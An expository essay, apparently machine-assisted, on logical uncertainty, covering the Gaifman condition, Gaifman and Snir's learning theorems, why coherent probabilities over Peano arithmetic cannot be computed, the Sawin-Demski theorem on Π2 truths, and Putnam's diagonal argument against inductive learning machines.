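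This class is smaller than the class of consistent sentences. If the only name in the language is a, the sentence "a has F, but something lacks F" is consistent, but the thing that lacks F can't have a name. The Gaifman condition makes "everything has F" as probable as "a has F", so the sentence gets probability 0. In the language of PA, "PA is inconsistent" is also outside the class if PA is consistent, because no numeral then names the code of a proof of 0 = 1. Demski's prior and every assignment that is non-dogmatic over the sentences consistent with PA give this sentence a positive probability, so they all violate the Gaifman condition.

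The theorem gives no upper bound on how many instances the reasoner will need. It also doesn't provide a program for computing the probabilities, since no program can decide which sentences have a separating model.

### Gaifman and Snir's worlds

Gaifman and Snir avoid unnamed exceptions by fixing the domain. Their language adds finitely many empirical predicates or function symbols, such as "raven v is black", to the language of arithmetic. Every world has the ordinary natural numbers as its objects and the same true arithmetic. Worlds differ only in the empirical part, such as whether raven 13 is black. The Gaifman condition is one of their axioms for probability. A sentence of pure arithmetic has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so all the uncertainty is empirical.

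In this setting, the probabilities of finite combinations of observations, such as "raven 1 is black and raven 2 is not", determine the probability of every other sentence, because the Gaifman condition turns each quantifier into a limit and can be applied one quantifier at a time. Laplace's rule only gives the probability that the next raven is black, but it therefore also fixes the probability of "there are infinitely many non-black ravens". That probability is 1, since the unknown bias is below 1 with probability 1, and a coin with such a bias keeps producing exceptions.

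Gaifman and Snir's main theorem about learning covers all sentences of the language, not only universal ones. Suppose the reasoner tests a sequence of sentences that distinguishes any two worlds. If blackness is the only empirical predicate, "raven 1 is black", "raven 2 is black" and so on form such a sequence. Then for every sentence ψ, her probability for ψ given the results so far tends to 1 if ψ is true and to 0 if ψ is false, in almost all worlds, meaning all except a set to which her prior gives probability 0. The theorem also holds if she chooses each test based on earlier results, as long as her tests still distinguish almost all worlds from one another.

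The proof starts from the fact that, for any sentence ψ and any small ε, some statement about finitely many ravens agrees with ψ except in worlds whose total probability is below ε. If ψ is "all ravens are black", Cₙ is such a statement when n is large enough. Once the reasoner has observed those ravens, her probability for ψ differs from its truth value by less than 2ε on average across worlds. By Joseph Doob's martingale convergence theorem, a stronger result holds. As she observes more ravens, her probability for ψ converges to its truth value in every world outside a set of probability 0.

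In the theorem's second part, two reasoners with compatible priors see the same evidence, and the largest difference between their probabilities for any sentence tends to 0, almost surely. Two priors are compatible if neither gives probability 0 to a set of worlds to which the other gives positive probability. If two reasoners use the raven mixture, one with weight 0.1 on the universal claim and the other with 0.01, their probabilities for the claim after 899 black ravens are about 0.99 and 0.90, and further black ravens bring them closer. But the first reasoner's prior is not compatible with that of someone who uses Laplace's rule alone. If every raven is black, the first reasoner's probability for the universal claim approaches 1, while the Laplace reasoner's stays at 0.

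### Almost surely, by whose measure?

If all ravens are black, a reasoner who uses Laplace's rule never learns it. This does not contradict the theorem, because her prior gives it probability 0. The raven mixture fixes this failure but not others. Suppose exactly one raven is white and the rest are black. When a reasoner who uses the mixture sees the white raven, she rules out "all ravens are black" and is left with only Laplace's rule, so she becomes certain that infinitely many more non-black ravens exist. She stays certain of this no matter how many black ravens she sees afterwards.

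A critic can therefore object that the theorem shows only the reasoner's confidence in herself. Gaifman and Snir concede much of this. They call the result an "inner justification", which does not justify any particular prior, and compare it to the law of large numbers. They add that estimating how long convergence will take requires further assumptions.

In 2013 the philosopher Gordon Belot sharpened the objection. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) discusses his version in detail. Belot objects that a reasoner is mathematically required to give probability 0 to her own failure, even when failure is typical in the topological sense. A set of sequences is typical in this sense if it contains every sequence that meets some countable list of conditions, where any finite run of data has a continuation that meets each condition. For example, whatever colours the first n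 ravens had, enough black ravens could follow to bring the proportion of black ones above 0.9, and enough white ravens after that could bring it below 0.1. So in a typical sequence the proportion swings back and forth forever. Yet a user of Laplace's rule is certain from the start that it converges to a limit, and no finite amount of data can change her mind.

Adam Elga replied in 2016 that the theorem depends on countable additivity, which de Finetti did not require of a coherent reasoner. In Gaifman and Snir's setting, giving it up means giving up the Gaifman condition. A variant of the earlier example shows that a reasoner without countable additivity can admit in advance that she may never learn the truth. She gives probability 0.1 to the world in which all ravens are black, and another 0.1 to worlds with exactly one non-black raven. A lottery over all the natural numbers, in which each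 number has probability 0, decides which raven that is. The remaining 0.8 follows Laplace's rule. However many black ravens she sees, her probability for the universal claim stays below 1/2, so if all ravens are black, she will never learn it. In 2019 Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart went further and described finitely additive priors that give positive probability to every typical set, a property they called "reasonable modesty".

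Gong and colleagues answer that such priors can be worse than immodest. They call a sequence of data deceptive if it drives the reasoner's probability for a false hypothesis to 1, as the single white raven did. The reasoner can't tell this certainty from certainty about a truth. A reasoner with a countably additive prior at least gives deception probability 0. Gong and colleagues show that the priors in Nielsen and Stewart's first construction are bound to be deceptive about certain hypotheses. A reasoner with such a prior may give her own deception a positive probability and yet treat her eventual certainty as a sign of truth. A second construction of Nielsen and Stewart's rules out learning about the unobserved parameters of all familiar statistical models. Dropping countable additivity therefore lets a reasoner acknowledge that she may fail, but it doesn't make her any better at finding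 the truth.

The more practical response is to keep countable additivity and choose a prior that gives probability 0 to fewer hypotheses, as the raven mixture did for one claim. Gaifman and Snir show that if a program can compute a prior's probabilities for finite combinations of observations, the prior still gives probability 0 to some universal claim that could be true. Their construction goes through the ravens in order and computes the prior's probability that each one is black, given the colours before it. It makes the raven black if this probability is at most about 1/2, and white otherwise. The prior never gives the actual colour much more than an even chance, so it gives the whole sequence probability 0. But a program generates the sequence, so the language can express "every raven has the colour this program prints". This universal claim is true in the constructed world, and its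 probability remains 0 after any number of instances. The idea of constructing a sequence from the prior in this way comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

A more complex prior can give that claim a positive probability. Gaifman and Snir rank priors by how many alternating quantifiers it takes to define them in arithmetic. For each rank, some prior one rank higher gives positive probability to every set of worlds that has positive probability under at least one prior of the lower rank. The reasoner can therefore always become less dogmatic by moving to a prior that is harder to compute, but every prior definable in arithmetic is dogmatic about some consistent sentence of their language.

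## Can a coherent assignment be computed?

Gaifman and Snir rank priors by how hard they are to define, but they consider only the probabilities of finite combinations of observations. They leave out other sentences because the reasoner in their framework already knows every truth of arithmetic, so no formula of arithmetic can define a prior's probabilities for all sentences. Someone who is unsure about arithmetic cannot leave out its sentences, so she needs to know whether a program can calculate their probabilities too.

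### Putnam's two demands

Putnam (1956), in *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages*, took up the common complaint that Carnap had defined probabilities only for very simple languages, when formalising empirical science would require much richer ones. In the 1960s, Putnam proposed thinking of an inductive logic as the design for a "learning machine", a computer that extrapolates regularities from the data it receives. Mercier and colleagues turn these ideas into two conditions: the language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and the probabilities should be accessible to those who reason with them. They think the first condition requires at least the language of arithmetic, and the second ideally requires that a program can compute the probabilities.

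A dispute between Putnam and Carnap shows why arithmetic matters for assigning probabilities to scientific laws. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg recounts Putnam's example of a law on which the objects at prime-numbered positions in a sequence are red. A language with only "red" and names for the positions cannot express this law, because it cannot express "prime". Putnam held that ordinary scientific methods could establish such a law, so an adequate account of those methods must allow for it. Carnap replied that no physicist would take the law seriously, and he wanted to consider only laws that make each object depend on a fixed number of the objects just before it. Mercier and colleagues go beyond arithmetic, since physics and statistics use real and complex analysis, which needs a richer language.

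Computable probabilities are the most accessible, followed by limit-computable ones, then those that require a limit of limits, and so on. A quantity is definable in arithmetic if some formula picks out, for every n, a fraction within 1/n of it. The definable quantities are exactly those that a program can reach through finitely many nested limits.

### The Gaifman condition leaves no uncertainty about arithmetic

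Suppose that P is coherent over PA and also satisfies the Gaifman condition, with the numerals 0, 1, 2, … as names. Mercier and colleagues prove that P then gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true in the standard model and 0 to every sentence that is false in it. Their printed version has a product where the second axiom of coherence needs a sum, and it passes over the false Σ1 sentences, but both slips are easy to repair. The proof works upwards through the grades of sentences:

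1. *Checks on particular numbers.* PA proves a sentence such as "17 is prime" if it is true and refutes it if it is false, so P gives it the right value.
2. *Σ1 sentences.* Let φ be "some number passes the check". If φ is true, PA proves it, and P(φ) = 1. If φ is false, PA refutes "0 passes", "1 passes" and so on, so "one of 0, …, n passes" has probability 0 for every n. By the Gaifman condition, P(φ) is the limit of these probabilities, which is 0.
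3. *Π1 sentences.* Each is equivalent to the negation of a Σ1 sentence, and P(not-φ) = 1 − P(φ).
4. *Σ2 sentences.* Let φ be "there is an x such that ψ(x)", where each ψ(k) is a Π1 sentence. If φ is true, some ψ(k) is true and has probability 1 by step 3. It implies φ, so P(φ) = 1. If φ is false, every ψ(k) has probability 0. So does "ψ(0) or … or ψ(n)" for every n, and the limit is again 0.
5. *Higher grades.* Negation takes care of the Π2 sentences, the argument of step 4 takes care of the Σ3 sentences, and so on. Every sentence of arithmetic is provably equivalent to one with all its quantifiers at the front, so the argument reaches it after finitely many steps.

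If PA is consistent, "PA is inconsistent" is a false Σ1 sentence, so step 2 gives it probability 0, although PA cannot refute it. The twin prime conjecture gets probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Only one assignment satisfies all the requirements, and a reasoner who had it would have no logical uncertainty about arithmetic.

No formula of arithmetic can define this assignment, P, either. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula is satisfied by exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. If there were such a formula, Gödel's method would produce a sentence L equivalent to "the code of L does not satisfy the formula", and L would be true exactly if it were not true. If some formula defined P, we could use it to define an estimate of P(φ) within 1/4 for every φ, and this estimate would be above 1/2 exactly when φ is true. "The estimate is above 1/2" would then be a formula of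 the kind that Tarski's theorem rules out. Any limit of limits of limits of computable functions can be defined by a formula of arithmetic, so P cannot be computed even in that weaker sense.

Gaifman and Snir avoid this result by calling a prior definable if its probabilities for finite combinations of observations are definable. Mercier and colleagues object that the definable part then doesn't cover complex sentences, which were the reason for wanting a rich language. Definable probabilities for observations may still be enough for a physicist who takes mathematics for granted, but they don't help someone whose uncertainty is about mathematics.

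Deleting the Gaifman condition from the axioms is not enough to repair their framework. Another axiom gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true in all worlds, and the same arithmetical sentences are true in every world, so the reasoner would still be certain of every arithmetical truth. Mercier and colleagues also argue that the condition follows from the other axioms, because every world has the ordinary numbers as its only objects. But their argument needs countable additivity, which the other axioms do not guarantee. Suppose exactly one raven is white, and a lottery that gives each number probability 0 picks which one. Then "some raven is white" has probability 1, while "raven n is white" has probability 0 for every n. To escape the undefinability result, one must admit models with objects besides the ordinary numbers and require certainty only about what PA proves, which brings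 us back to plain coherence over PA.

### A limit-computable assignment

Without the Gaifman condition, an assignment can be limit-computable. Mercier and colleagues use a construction that Solomon Feferman carried out within PA in 1960. It works like the coin-tossing process, but instead of tossing a coin, it accepts every sentence that PA and the earlier decisions do not refute. A program cannot make these decisions with certainty, but it can guess. At stage s, it goes through the list using only the refutations it has found in s steps of searching.

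These guesses eventually settle. The decision about the first sentence can change only once, from "accept" to "reject". The program may then have to reconsider the second sentence, and that decision can change once for each decision about the first. So the first two decisions can change at most three times, and the first n at most 2ⁿ − 1 times. For the first twenty sentences, the limit is about a million changes, and nobody can calculate in general how long to wait for the last one.

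Evidence cannot change the probabilities given by a single completion, so Mercier and colleagues mix several. Suppose they mix two, one built from PA plus "raven 1 is black", with weight 0.7, and the other from PA plus "raven 1 is not black", with weight 0.3. The mixture is still limit-computable, and seeing raven 1 now changes the reasoner's probabilities. It changes them too much, however, because it leaves only one completion and so makes her certain of the colour of every other raven. With m completions, at most m − 1 observations can change her probabilities.

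The coin-tossing assignment does not have this problem, since it is non-dogmatic over all the sentences consistent with PA. It is also limit-computable, because the probability of the nth sentence depends on the answers to finitely many questions of the form "do PA and these sentences lead to a contradiction?" A program can start with the answer "no" to each question and change it to "yes" if it finds a contradiction.

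### Why no program can compute one

Mercier and colleagues also prove that no coherent assignment over PA is computable. Suppose that a program could compute such an assignment P to any precision. A second program could then use it to build a completion of PA:

1. List all the sentences of arithmetic as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ….
2. Compute P(φ₁) and P(not-φ₁) more and more precisely, until one of them is certain to be above 0. This must happen, because they add up to 1. Keep that sentence and call it ψ₁.
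3. Do the same with P(ψ₁ and φ₂) and P(ψ₁ and not-φ₂). They add up to P(ψ₁), which is positive, so at least one of them is positive too. Keep φ₂ or not-φ₂ accordingly.
4. Continue through the list.

The program has to keep whichever of φₙ and not-φₙ passes the test first. It can confirm that a probability is positive once the estimate exceeds its margin of error, but if the probability is 0, better estimates may never rule out a tiny positive value. A program that had to settle φₙ before testing not-φₙ might therefore run forever.

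At every stage, the sentences kept so far have a positive probability of all being true. A coherent assignment gives probability 0 to anything PA refutes, so PA does not refute their conjunction. By compactness, the whole collection is consistent with PA. It also contains every sentence or its negation, so it is a completion of PA. To decide whether a given sentence belongs to it, one runs the program until it reaches that sentence.

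But no program can decide which sentences belong to a completion of PA. Suppose a program D did this, answering "yes" for the sentences in the completion and "no" for all others. Gödel's method gives a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "D answers 'no' when given G". If D answers "no", PA can prove that it does by going through the finite computation. PA then proves G, so G belongs to the completion. If D answers "yes", PA proves in the same way that D does not answer "no". PA then proves not-G, so G does not belong to the completion. Either way, D gives the wrong answer about G.

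Adding axioms to PA does not make a coherent assignment computable, because an assignment that is coherent over a stronger theory is also coherent over PA. A richer language for physics does not help either if its theory includes PA, since the assignment must still cover the sentences of arithmetic.

### Where computation succeeds

Giving every theorem of PA probability 1 does not by itself identify the theorems, because an assignment may also give probability 1 to sentences that are not theorems. The explanation that Mercier and colleagues give for their result is therefore too quick. They remark that the result is perhaps not surprising in retrospect, since no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, and they reason that an assignment which gives every theorem probability 1 must have some way of identifying them. The same reasoning fails for pure logic, which has no axioms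 about any particular subject. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no program can decide which sentences are logical truths if the language has a two-place relation such as "x is taller than y", yet some coherent assignments over pure logic are easy to compute.

In a model with three people and a complete record of who is taller than whom, a program can check any sentence by going through the people, however many quantifiers the sentence has. If this model gets all the weight, every sentence true in it has probability 1 and every other sentence has probability 0. For less extreme probabilities, a program can list all the finite models and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. To find a sentence's probability to within 2⁻ⁿ, it only has to check the sentence in the first n models. Every sentence that is true in some finite model then has a positive probability.

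Unlike some theories, PA has no computable completion. The argument that turned P into a completion works for any theory, so a theory without a computable completion has no computable coherent assignment. Conversely, if a theory has a computable completion, assigning probability 1 to the sentences in that completion and 0 to all others gives a computable coherent assignment. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is an example. Its usual axioms prove or refute every sentence, and in 1929 Mojżesz Presburger found a method for determining which. Its only coherent assignment is therefore computable, but gives every sentence probability 0 or 1.

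A program can compute a coherent assignment for languages with only one-place predicates, such as "is a raven" and "is black". It can decide whether any given sentence of such a language is consistent, so it can calculate the coin-tossing probabilities exactly, and every consistent sentence gets a positive probability. Carnap's language was even simpler, with no quantifiers.

With a two-place relation, this is no longer possible. The mixture of finite models gives probability 0 to any sentence that is true only in infinite models, such as the conjunction of "for every person there is a taller one", "nobody is taller than themselves" and "if a is taller than b and b is taller than c, then a is taller than c". Adding some infinite models to the mixture could give this sentence positive probability, but Church's theorem shows that no computable assignment can be positive on every consistent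 sentence. Suppose that P were such an assignment. A program could then decide whether φ is a logical truth by searching for a proof of φ while computing P(not-φ) more and more precisely. If φ is a logical truth, the program finds a proof. Otherwise, not-φ is consistent, so P(not-φ) is positive and the program eventually confirms that it is. The program would therefore always get an answer, which contradicts Church's theorem.

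Robinson arithmetic is roughly PA without induction. It has finitely many axioms, so a single sentence R can state them all. Any computable coherent assignment over pure logic, in a language with 0, successor, addition and multiplication, must give R probability 0. If P(R) were positive, the conditional probabilities P(φ and R)/P(R) would be computable and coherent over Robinson arithmetic. The argument about D and G rules this out, since Robinson arithmetic is strong enough for that argument. So a reasoner with such an assignment is certain from the start that at least one elementary rule of arithmetic is false.

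### Are limit-computable probabilities any use?

Mercier and colleagues conclude that a limit-computable assignment is "as useless as a function that cannot be arithmetically defined", because the current estimate comes with no sign of how wrong it is. They note that statisticians also rely on limits, but argue that statisticians have results about how fast their methods converge, and that sensible scientists trust a method on finite data only if the rate is reasonable. A reasoner cares more about her probabilities given the evidence than about her prior, but these have the same defect. They are ratios of prior probabilities, so they are also limit-computable.

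No program could remove the defect. If a program could calculate, for each sentence, how long to wait until the estimates stay within a given margin of the true probability, it could compute the assignment, which is impossible. Nor can a program produce, for every sentence, estimates that only ever rise towards the true probability. Such estimates would at least allow a reasoner to say "the probability is 0.3 or more". But since P(φ) = 1 − P(not-φ), rising estimates for not-φ give falling estimates for φ, so the program could bound each probability from both sides and compute it.

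Solomonoff induction has a similar problem. Sterkenburg explains that Leonid Levin's version of it learns every computable pattern, as Putnam demanded, but is computable only in a weaker sense. A program can approach the probability of each finite sequence from below. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and the ratio can rise or fall as both estimates rise. Sterkenburg concludes that the method does not escape Putnam's argument.

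*Inductive Coherence* (2016) responds to the same impossibility by studying approximations. It considers programs that output a sequence of probabilities for each sentence and whose limits form a coherent assignment. The aim is to give reasonable probabilities to claims about computations that are too large to run. The limit can't provide these, because it gives every claim about the result of a finite computation probability 1 or 0. A reasoner would have to use the estimates the program outputs along the way, and coherence constrains only their limit.

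As Sterkenburg describes it, the method Putnam himself preferred to Carnap's takes hypotheses in the order in which people propose them and uses the first one that fits all the data so far. If someone proposes the true computable hypothesis, the method eventually adopts it for good, but nobody can tell when this has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* traces a tradition of learning theory to Putnam and Mark Gold. The guesses at a completion of PA are similar, with refutations in place of data. But a false scientific hypothesis often makes a wrong prediction soon after it is adopted, whereas a wrong guess about a sentence of arithmetic can survive for longer than anyone could ever compute.

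The comparison with undefinable assignments still seems to understate what a program can do. A program that approximates a coherent assignment eventually gives each theorem of PA a probability close to 1 and keeps it there. No program's guesses about truth in the standard model converge to the correct truth value for every sentence.

In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild, a co-author of the 2026 results, argues that a norm no program could follow does not bind people or computers, because "ought" implies "can". By this test, nobody is obliged to be coherent over PA, but they could be obliged to become coherent in the limit, since programs can do that. Lopez-Wild also objects that, under norms for ideal reasoners, a careful planner and someone who consults tea leaves are equally irrational. Convergence has a similar weakness, because it puts no constraint on any finite stretch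 of estimates. A program could choose its first trillion estimates arbitrarily and still converge to a coherent assignment. A useful standard would also have to apply to those early estimates, and Garrabrant and colleagues tried to provide one with logical inductors.

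## Which truths of arithmetic can be learned in the limit?

Coherence puts few constraints on the probabilities of sentences that PA leaves open. A limit-computable assignment can be coherent and still give "PA is consistent" a probability of 0.01. A stronger requirement is that the estimates for true sentences tend to 1, at least for sentences at the lower levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. The evidence for these estimates comes from further computation. Instances of Goldbach's conjecture cannot change a coherent reasoner's probability for it, but the program that computes the reasoner's estimates can check one even number after another and raise its estimate for the conjecture.

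Σ1 truths need no extra condition, because PA proves all of them. Π1 truths seem the natural next step, since a program that guesses "true" until it finds a counterexample is eventually right about each Π1 sentence. They would also be worth learning, because they include the consistency of every consistent set of axioms that a program can list. A reasoner who learned all Π1 truths would come to accept that PA is consistent, that PA with this added as an axiom is consistent, and so on, although PA proves none of these statements.

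### The theorem of Sawin and Demski

At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski found an obstacle to learning arithmetic in the limit. According to the abstract of their write-up, given in MIRI's 2014 announcement *New report*, a rational agent might reasonably become ever more confident of a true Π1 statement as it sees more examples. But an agent that does this and also has "some plausible coherence properties" must assign "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" to some short true Π2 statements.

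Suppose a program's estimates converge to a coherent assignment P over PA, and P gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. Then, by the theorem, for every ε > 0 some true Π2 sentence has probability below ε. The proof uses only two consequences of coherence, that a sentence is never more probable than what it implies and that P(not-φ) = 1 − P(φ).

1. *True Σ2 sentences have probability 1.* A true sentence of the form "there is an x such that every y passes the check" follows from a true Π1 sentence about one particular x, which has probability 1.
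2. *False Π2 sentences have probability 0.* The negation of a false Π2 sentence is equivalent to a true Σ2 sentence, which has probability 1.
3. *Suppose every true Π2 sentence had a positive probability.* Then a Π2 sentence would be true exactly when there are numbers n and s such that all the program's estimates for it from stage s on are above 1/n. This condition has Σ2 form, so some Σ2 formula T would hold of exactly the true Π2 sentences.
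4. *No Σ2 formula does that.* The negation of T has Π2 form, so Gödel's method gives a Π2 sentence L equivalent to "T does not hold of L". L would then be true exactly if it were not true.

So some true Π2 sentence has probability 0.

### A program that halts on every input

"This program halts on every input" is a typical Π2 sentence, because it means that for every input, there is some number of steps after which the program has stopped. A sentence of this kind can serve as the example whose existence the theorem guarantees. Let H be the sentence "M halts on every input", where M is the program described below. M can mention H because a standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.

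*On input k, go through the stages k, k + 1, k + 2, … of the reasoner's estimates for H. Halt at the first stage where the estimate is below 1/k.* (On input 0, M halts at once.)

Suppose M ran forever on some input k. Then "M never halts on input k" would be a true Π1 sentence and have probability 1. Since it contradicts H, H would have probability 0, and the estimates for H would eventually fall below 1/k. But then M would halt on k, contrary to the assumption. So M halts on every input, and H is true. However, M halts on input k only if the estimate for H falls below 1/k at stage k or later. This happens for every k, so if the estimates converge, their limit is 0.

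H is not much longer than the program that computes the estimates, which may be why the abstract calls the sentences short.

People sometimes state the theorem with "probability 0" instead of "arbitrarily low". The stronger wording is correct if the estimates for H converge. If they might not converge, the argument shows only that they fall below each positive number at some stage, and they may rise again afterward.

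### Why no settled assignment learns every Π1 truth

A variation on this argument shows that the theorem's premises cannot all be true. Suppose a program keeps a verdict on each sentence, starting with "low". The verdict changes to "high" when the estimate for that sentence rises above 2/3, and back to "low" when it falls below 1/3. Since the estimates converge, each verdict changes only finitely often. We can use Gödel's method to construct a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "from some stage on, the verdict on G is always low".

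- Suppose the verdict on G settles at "low". Then for some s, "the verdict on G is low from stage s on" is a true Π1 sentence. It implies G, so it is at most as probable as G. The estimates for G no longer rise above 2/3, so P(G) is at most 2/3.
- Suppose it settles at "high". Then for some s, "the verdict on G is high from stage s on" is a true Π1 sentence. It implies not-G. The estimates for G no longer fall below 1/3, so P(not-G) is at most 2/3.

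Either way, some true Π1 sentence has a probability of at most 2/3. Choosing thresholds closer together brings this bound as close to 1/2 as we like. Under every limit-computable coherent assignment, the reasoner therefore remains in serious doubt about some true universal sentence, however long the program runs.

Sawin and Demski's theorem thus describes a case that cannot arise when a program's estimates settle. Such a program cannot learn all the Π1 truths, even if it is wrong about some Π2 truths. The theorem does apply to programs whose estimates may keep changing.

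### What can be given up?

The least drastic response is to accept a prior that leaves some Π1 truths in doubt, as Demski's does. His prior is computably approximable, as *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty A Modification to the Demski Prior* notes, so the bound of 2/3 applies to it. The bound also applies to the later variant that draws random programs.

In return, the reasoner avoids certainty in a falsehood. Demski's prior gives a positive probability to every sentence consistent with PA, and so to every true Π2 sentence if PA's theorems are true. If the program M halted on every input, H would be true and have probability 0, which this prior rules out. So M runs forever on some input k, and H is false, but the reasoner's estimates for H never again fall below 1/k. Logical inductors belong in the same group because, according to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*,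 they are approximable and give a positive probability to every consistent theory that a program can list.

First-order axioms cannot guarantee that the named objects are all the objects there are. A reasoner who is certain only of what follows from PA therefore always has to leave room for an exception that no numeral names, even when a claim has no counterexamples among the numerals. An empiricist may object that no uncertainty should remain once every observation in a sequence has been made, a view that Mercier and colleagues describe. This is convincing if every object has a name.

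Another response is to give up approximability and run the coin-tossing process from PA together with all the true Π1 sentences. The resulting assignment is coherent, and it gives every true Π1 and Σ2 sentence probability 1 and every true Π2 sentence a positive probability. But no program's estimates converge to it, because reaching it takes two nested limits and a program can only estimate even the successive approximations. The same difficulty arises one grade higher, because the argument about G, with one more limit, shows that some true Π2 sentence has a probability of at most 2/3. Each further grade of truths requires another limit, and an assignment that is certain of the truths of every grade cannot be defined in arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues consider limiting Gaifman and Snir's certainty about arithmetic to sentences up to a fixed grade. They reject this because computable priors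 would then cover only sentences whose quantifiers all have an upper bound, such as "some number below 1,000 passes the check".

A program can also produce estimates that never settle on some sentences. Suppose that at each stage it searches in a fixed order for a proof or refutation of φ from PA and the Π1 sentences it has not yet refuted. It gives φ an estimate of 1 or 0 according to which it finds first, or 1/2 if it finds neither. Any false Π1 sentence it relied on is eventually refuted, so the estimates for every true Π1 and Σ2 sentence tend to 1. The estimates may not settle for sentences like "this program halts on every input". While the program is still running on input 5, "it never halts on input 5" has not been refuted, so the search can use it to refute the sentence. Once the program halts on input 5, the same can happen with a slow input 6. By the theorem, the estimate for the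 true sentence H is close to 0 at infinitely many stages.

Finally, one could give up coherence. A program can guess the truth values of Π1 and Σ1 sentences directly and use Demski's prior for everything else. The estimates converge, and a reasoner who uses them learns every Π1 truth. But she may be certain that a program never halts on input 5 and only 60 per cent sure that there is an input on which it never halts. A bookie who notices this can make a Dutch book against her. She might reply that nobody can be sure that such bets will ever be settled, because there may be no proof that a program runs forever, even if it does.

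Avoiding the argument about G requires giving up the implication rule; weakening only the negation rule is not enough. Some proposals let P(φ) and P(not-φ) add up to less than 1, with the gap representing questions that may never be answered. The argument still holds under these proposals because, about negation, it assumes only that the two never add up to more than 1.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

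Putnam had used a construction of this kind against Carnap in the 1960s, applying it to a reasoner who learns from instances. Given any computable rule that predicts the colour of the next raven from the colours so far, the construction adds black ravens until the rule gives the next one more than an even chance of being black, makes that one white, and repeats. If at some point no number of black ravens raises the chance above 1/2, all the ravens from there on are black and the rule fails to learn this simple pattern. Otherwise the sequence contains infinitely many white ravens, each of which the rule gave more than an even chance of being black. A program can generate the sequence by running the rule, so in either case the rule fails to learn a computable pattern.

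Against Laplace's rule, the construction produces ravens whose colours alternate forever. The rule gives raven 1 a 1/2 chance of being black, so the construction makes it black. The chance for raven 2 is then 2/3, so it is white. The chance for raven 3 is back to 1/2, so it is black, and the pattern continues. After 999 alternating ravens, Laplace's rule still gives raven 1,000 a 501/1,001 chance of being black.

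Gaifman and Snir note that Putnam's construction proves a weaker claim than their version does. They also show that if one program can list a family of rules for colouring the ravens, some computable prior gives every rule in the family a positive probability. The family can easily include alternation. But Putnam's construction, applied to the new prior, yields a computable pattern that is not in the family, so no such list contains every computable pattern. According to Mercier and colleagues, Gaifman credits Putnam with first identifying the underlying trade-off between how much a language can express and how complex its probabilities must be, and considers this trade-off a neglected problem in the philosophy of probability.

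Putnam's argument does not apply to a limit-computable prior. For a language that describes ravens only by predicates such as "black", Gaifman and Snir construct a prior that gives every consistent Π1 sentence a positive probability and whose probabilities for finite combinations of observations are limit-computable. By the Gaifman condition, which their framework requires, a reasoner with this prior learns every true Π1 claim about ravens from its instances. The arithmetic case differs because this reasoner's prior already gives every arithmetical truth probability 1, and only her probabilities for observations have to be limit-computable.

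### Does Gaifman and Snir's Theorem 3.7 already contain the result?

Gaifman and Snir's success with Π1 sentences does not extend to Π2 sentences. Their Theorem 3.7 gives a single consistent Π2 sentence that has probability 0 under every prior definable in arithmetic.

The sentence, call it W, is true exactly if the black ravens are those whose numbers code true sentences of arithmetic. No formula of arithmetic defines truth, so W consists of rules for the colours. If n codes an equation between particular numbers, raven n is black exactly if the equation holds. The raven for not-ψ is black exactly if the raven for ψ is not, and there is a similar rule for "and". The raven for "every x has F" is black exactly if the ravens for all its instances are. Only one colouring obeys all the rules. The rule for "every" makes W a Π2 sentence, because it requires every false universal sentence to have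 an instance whose raven is not black.

Every definable prior gives W probability 0. Suppose one gave W a positive probability c. Then for any arithmetical sentence ψ with code number n, "W and raven n is black" would have probability c if ψ is true and 0 if ψ is false. Gaifman and Snir prove that if a formula defines a prior's probabilities for observations, another formula defines its probabilities for sentences with any fixed number of quantifiers. The statement "The probability of 'W and raven n is black' is above c/2" would therefore define truth in arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

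If the language can also record a number for each raven, such as its number of spots, even a Π1 sentence is enough. A raven has no spots if its sentence is true, and k + 1 spots if its sentence is a false universal claim with counterexample k. Since the number of spots gives the counterexample, the rules no longer need to include the claim that one exists.

Some researchers have asked in online discussions whether Gaifman and Snir's Theorem 3.7 already contains Sawin and Demski's result, and those who compared the two thought it probably does not. The differences support this view. Gaifman and Snir's priors assign probability 1 to every arithmetical truth, including H, so no program's estimates can converge to them on all sentences. Their theorem also concerns a claim about ravens that could be true but that every definable prior excludes, whereas Sawin and Demski's concerns a true sentence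 of pure arithmetic that depends on the program producing the estimates.

The two proofs nevertheless use the same idea. In both, false sentences receive probability 0, so if the true ones received a positive probability, a definition of the probabilities would give a definition of truth that cannot exist. Gaifman and Snir apply this to truth for all of arithmetic, which no formula defines. Sawin and Demski need it only for Π2 sentences. A formula can define truth for these sentences, but it must be more complex than the one that a program's converging estimates would provide.

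## Do beliefs settle when proofs arrive one at a time?

A program that approximates a coherent assignment recomputes its estimates when it finds a proof. According to *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2*, this generally gives a different result from conditioning on the proved sentence by Bayes' theorem. A program can instead start with probabilities that it can compute to any precision, and condition them on each theorem as its proof arrives. Demski proposed such a reasoner in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*. He wanted an agent to respond to a proof in the way its earlier self would have approved, because otherwise the earlier self would have a reason to rewrite the agent's program.

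No program can compute an assignment that is coherent over PA, so this reasoner's probabilities only have to be coherent over propositional logic. That is the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and it treats a sentence that begins with a quantifier as a single unit. Coherence of this kind therefore doesn't require "for every x, x = x" and "for every y, y = y" to have the same probability, although they mean the same thing. But truth tables can determine whether any finite set of sentences is propositionally consistent, so probabilities that are coherent over propositional logic are computable.

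Suppose that A and B are independent for her and each has probability 1/2. The four combinations of true and false then have probability 1/4 each. If she sees a proof of "A implies B", she rules out "A and not B", and the other three combinations rise to 1/3. A is true in one of them and B in two, so

P(A) falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and P(B) rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

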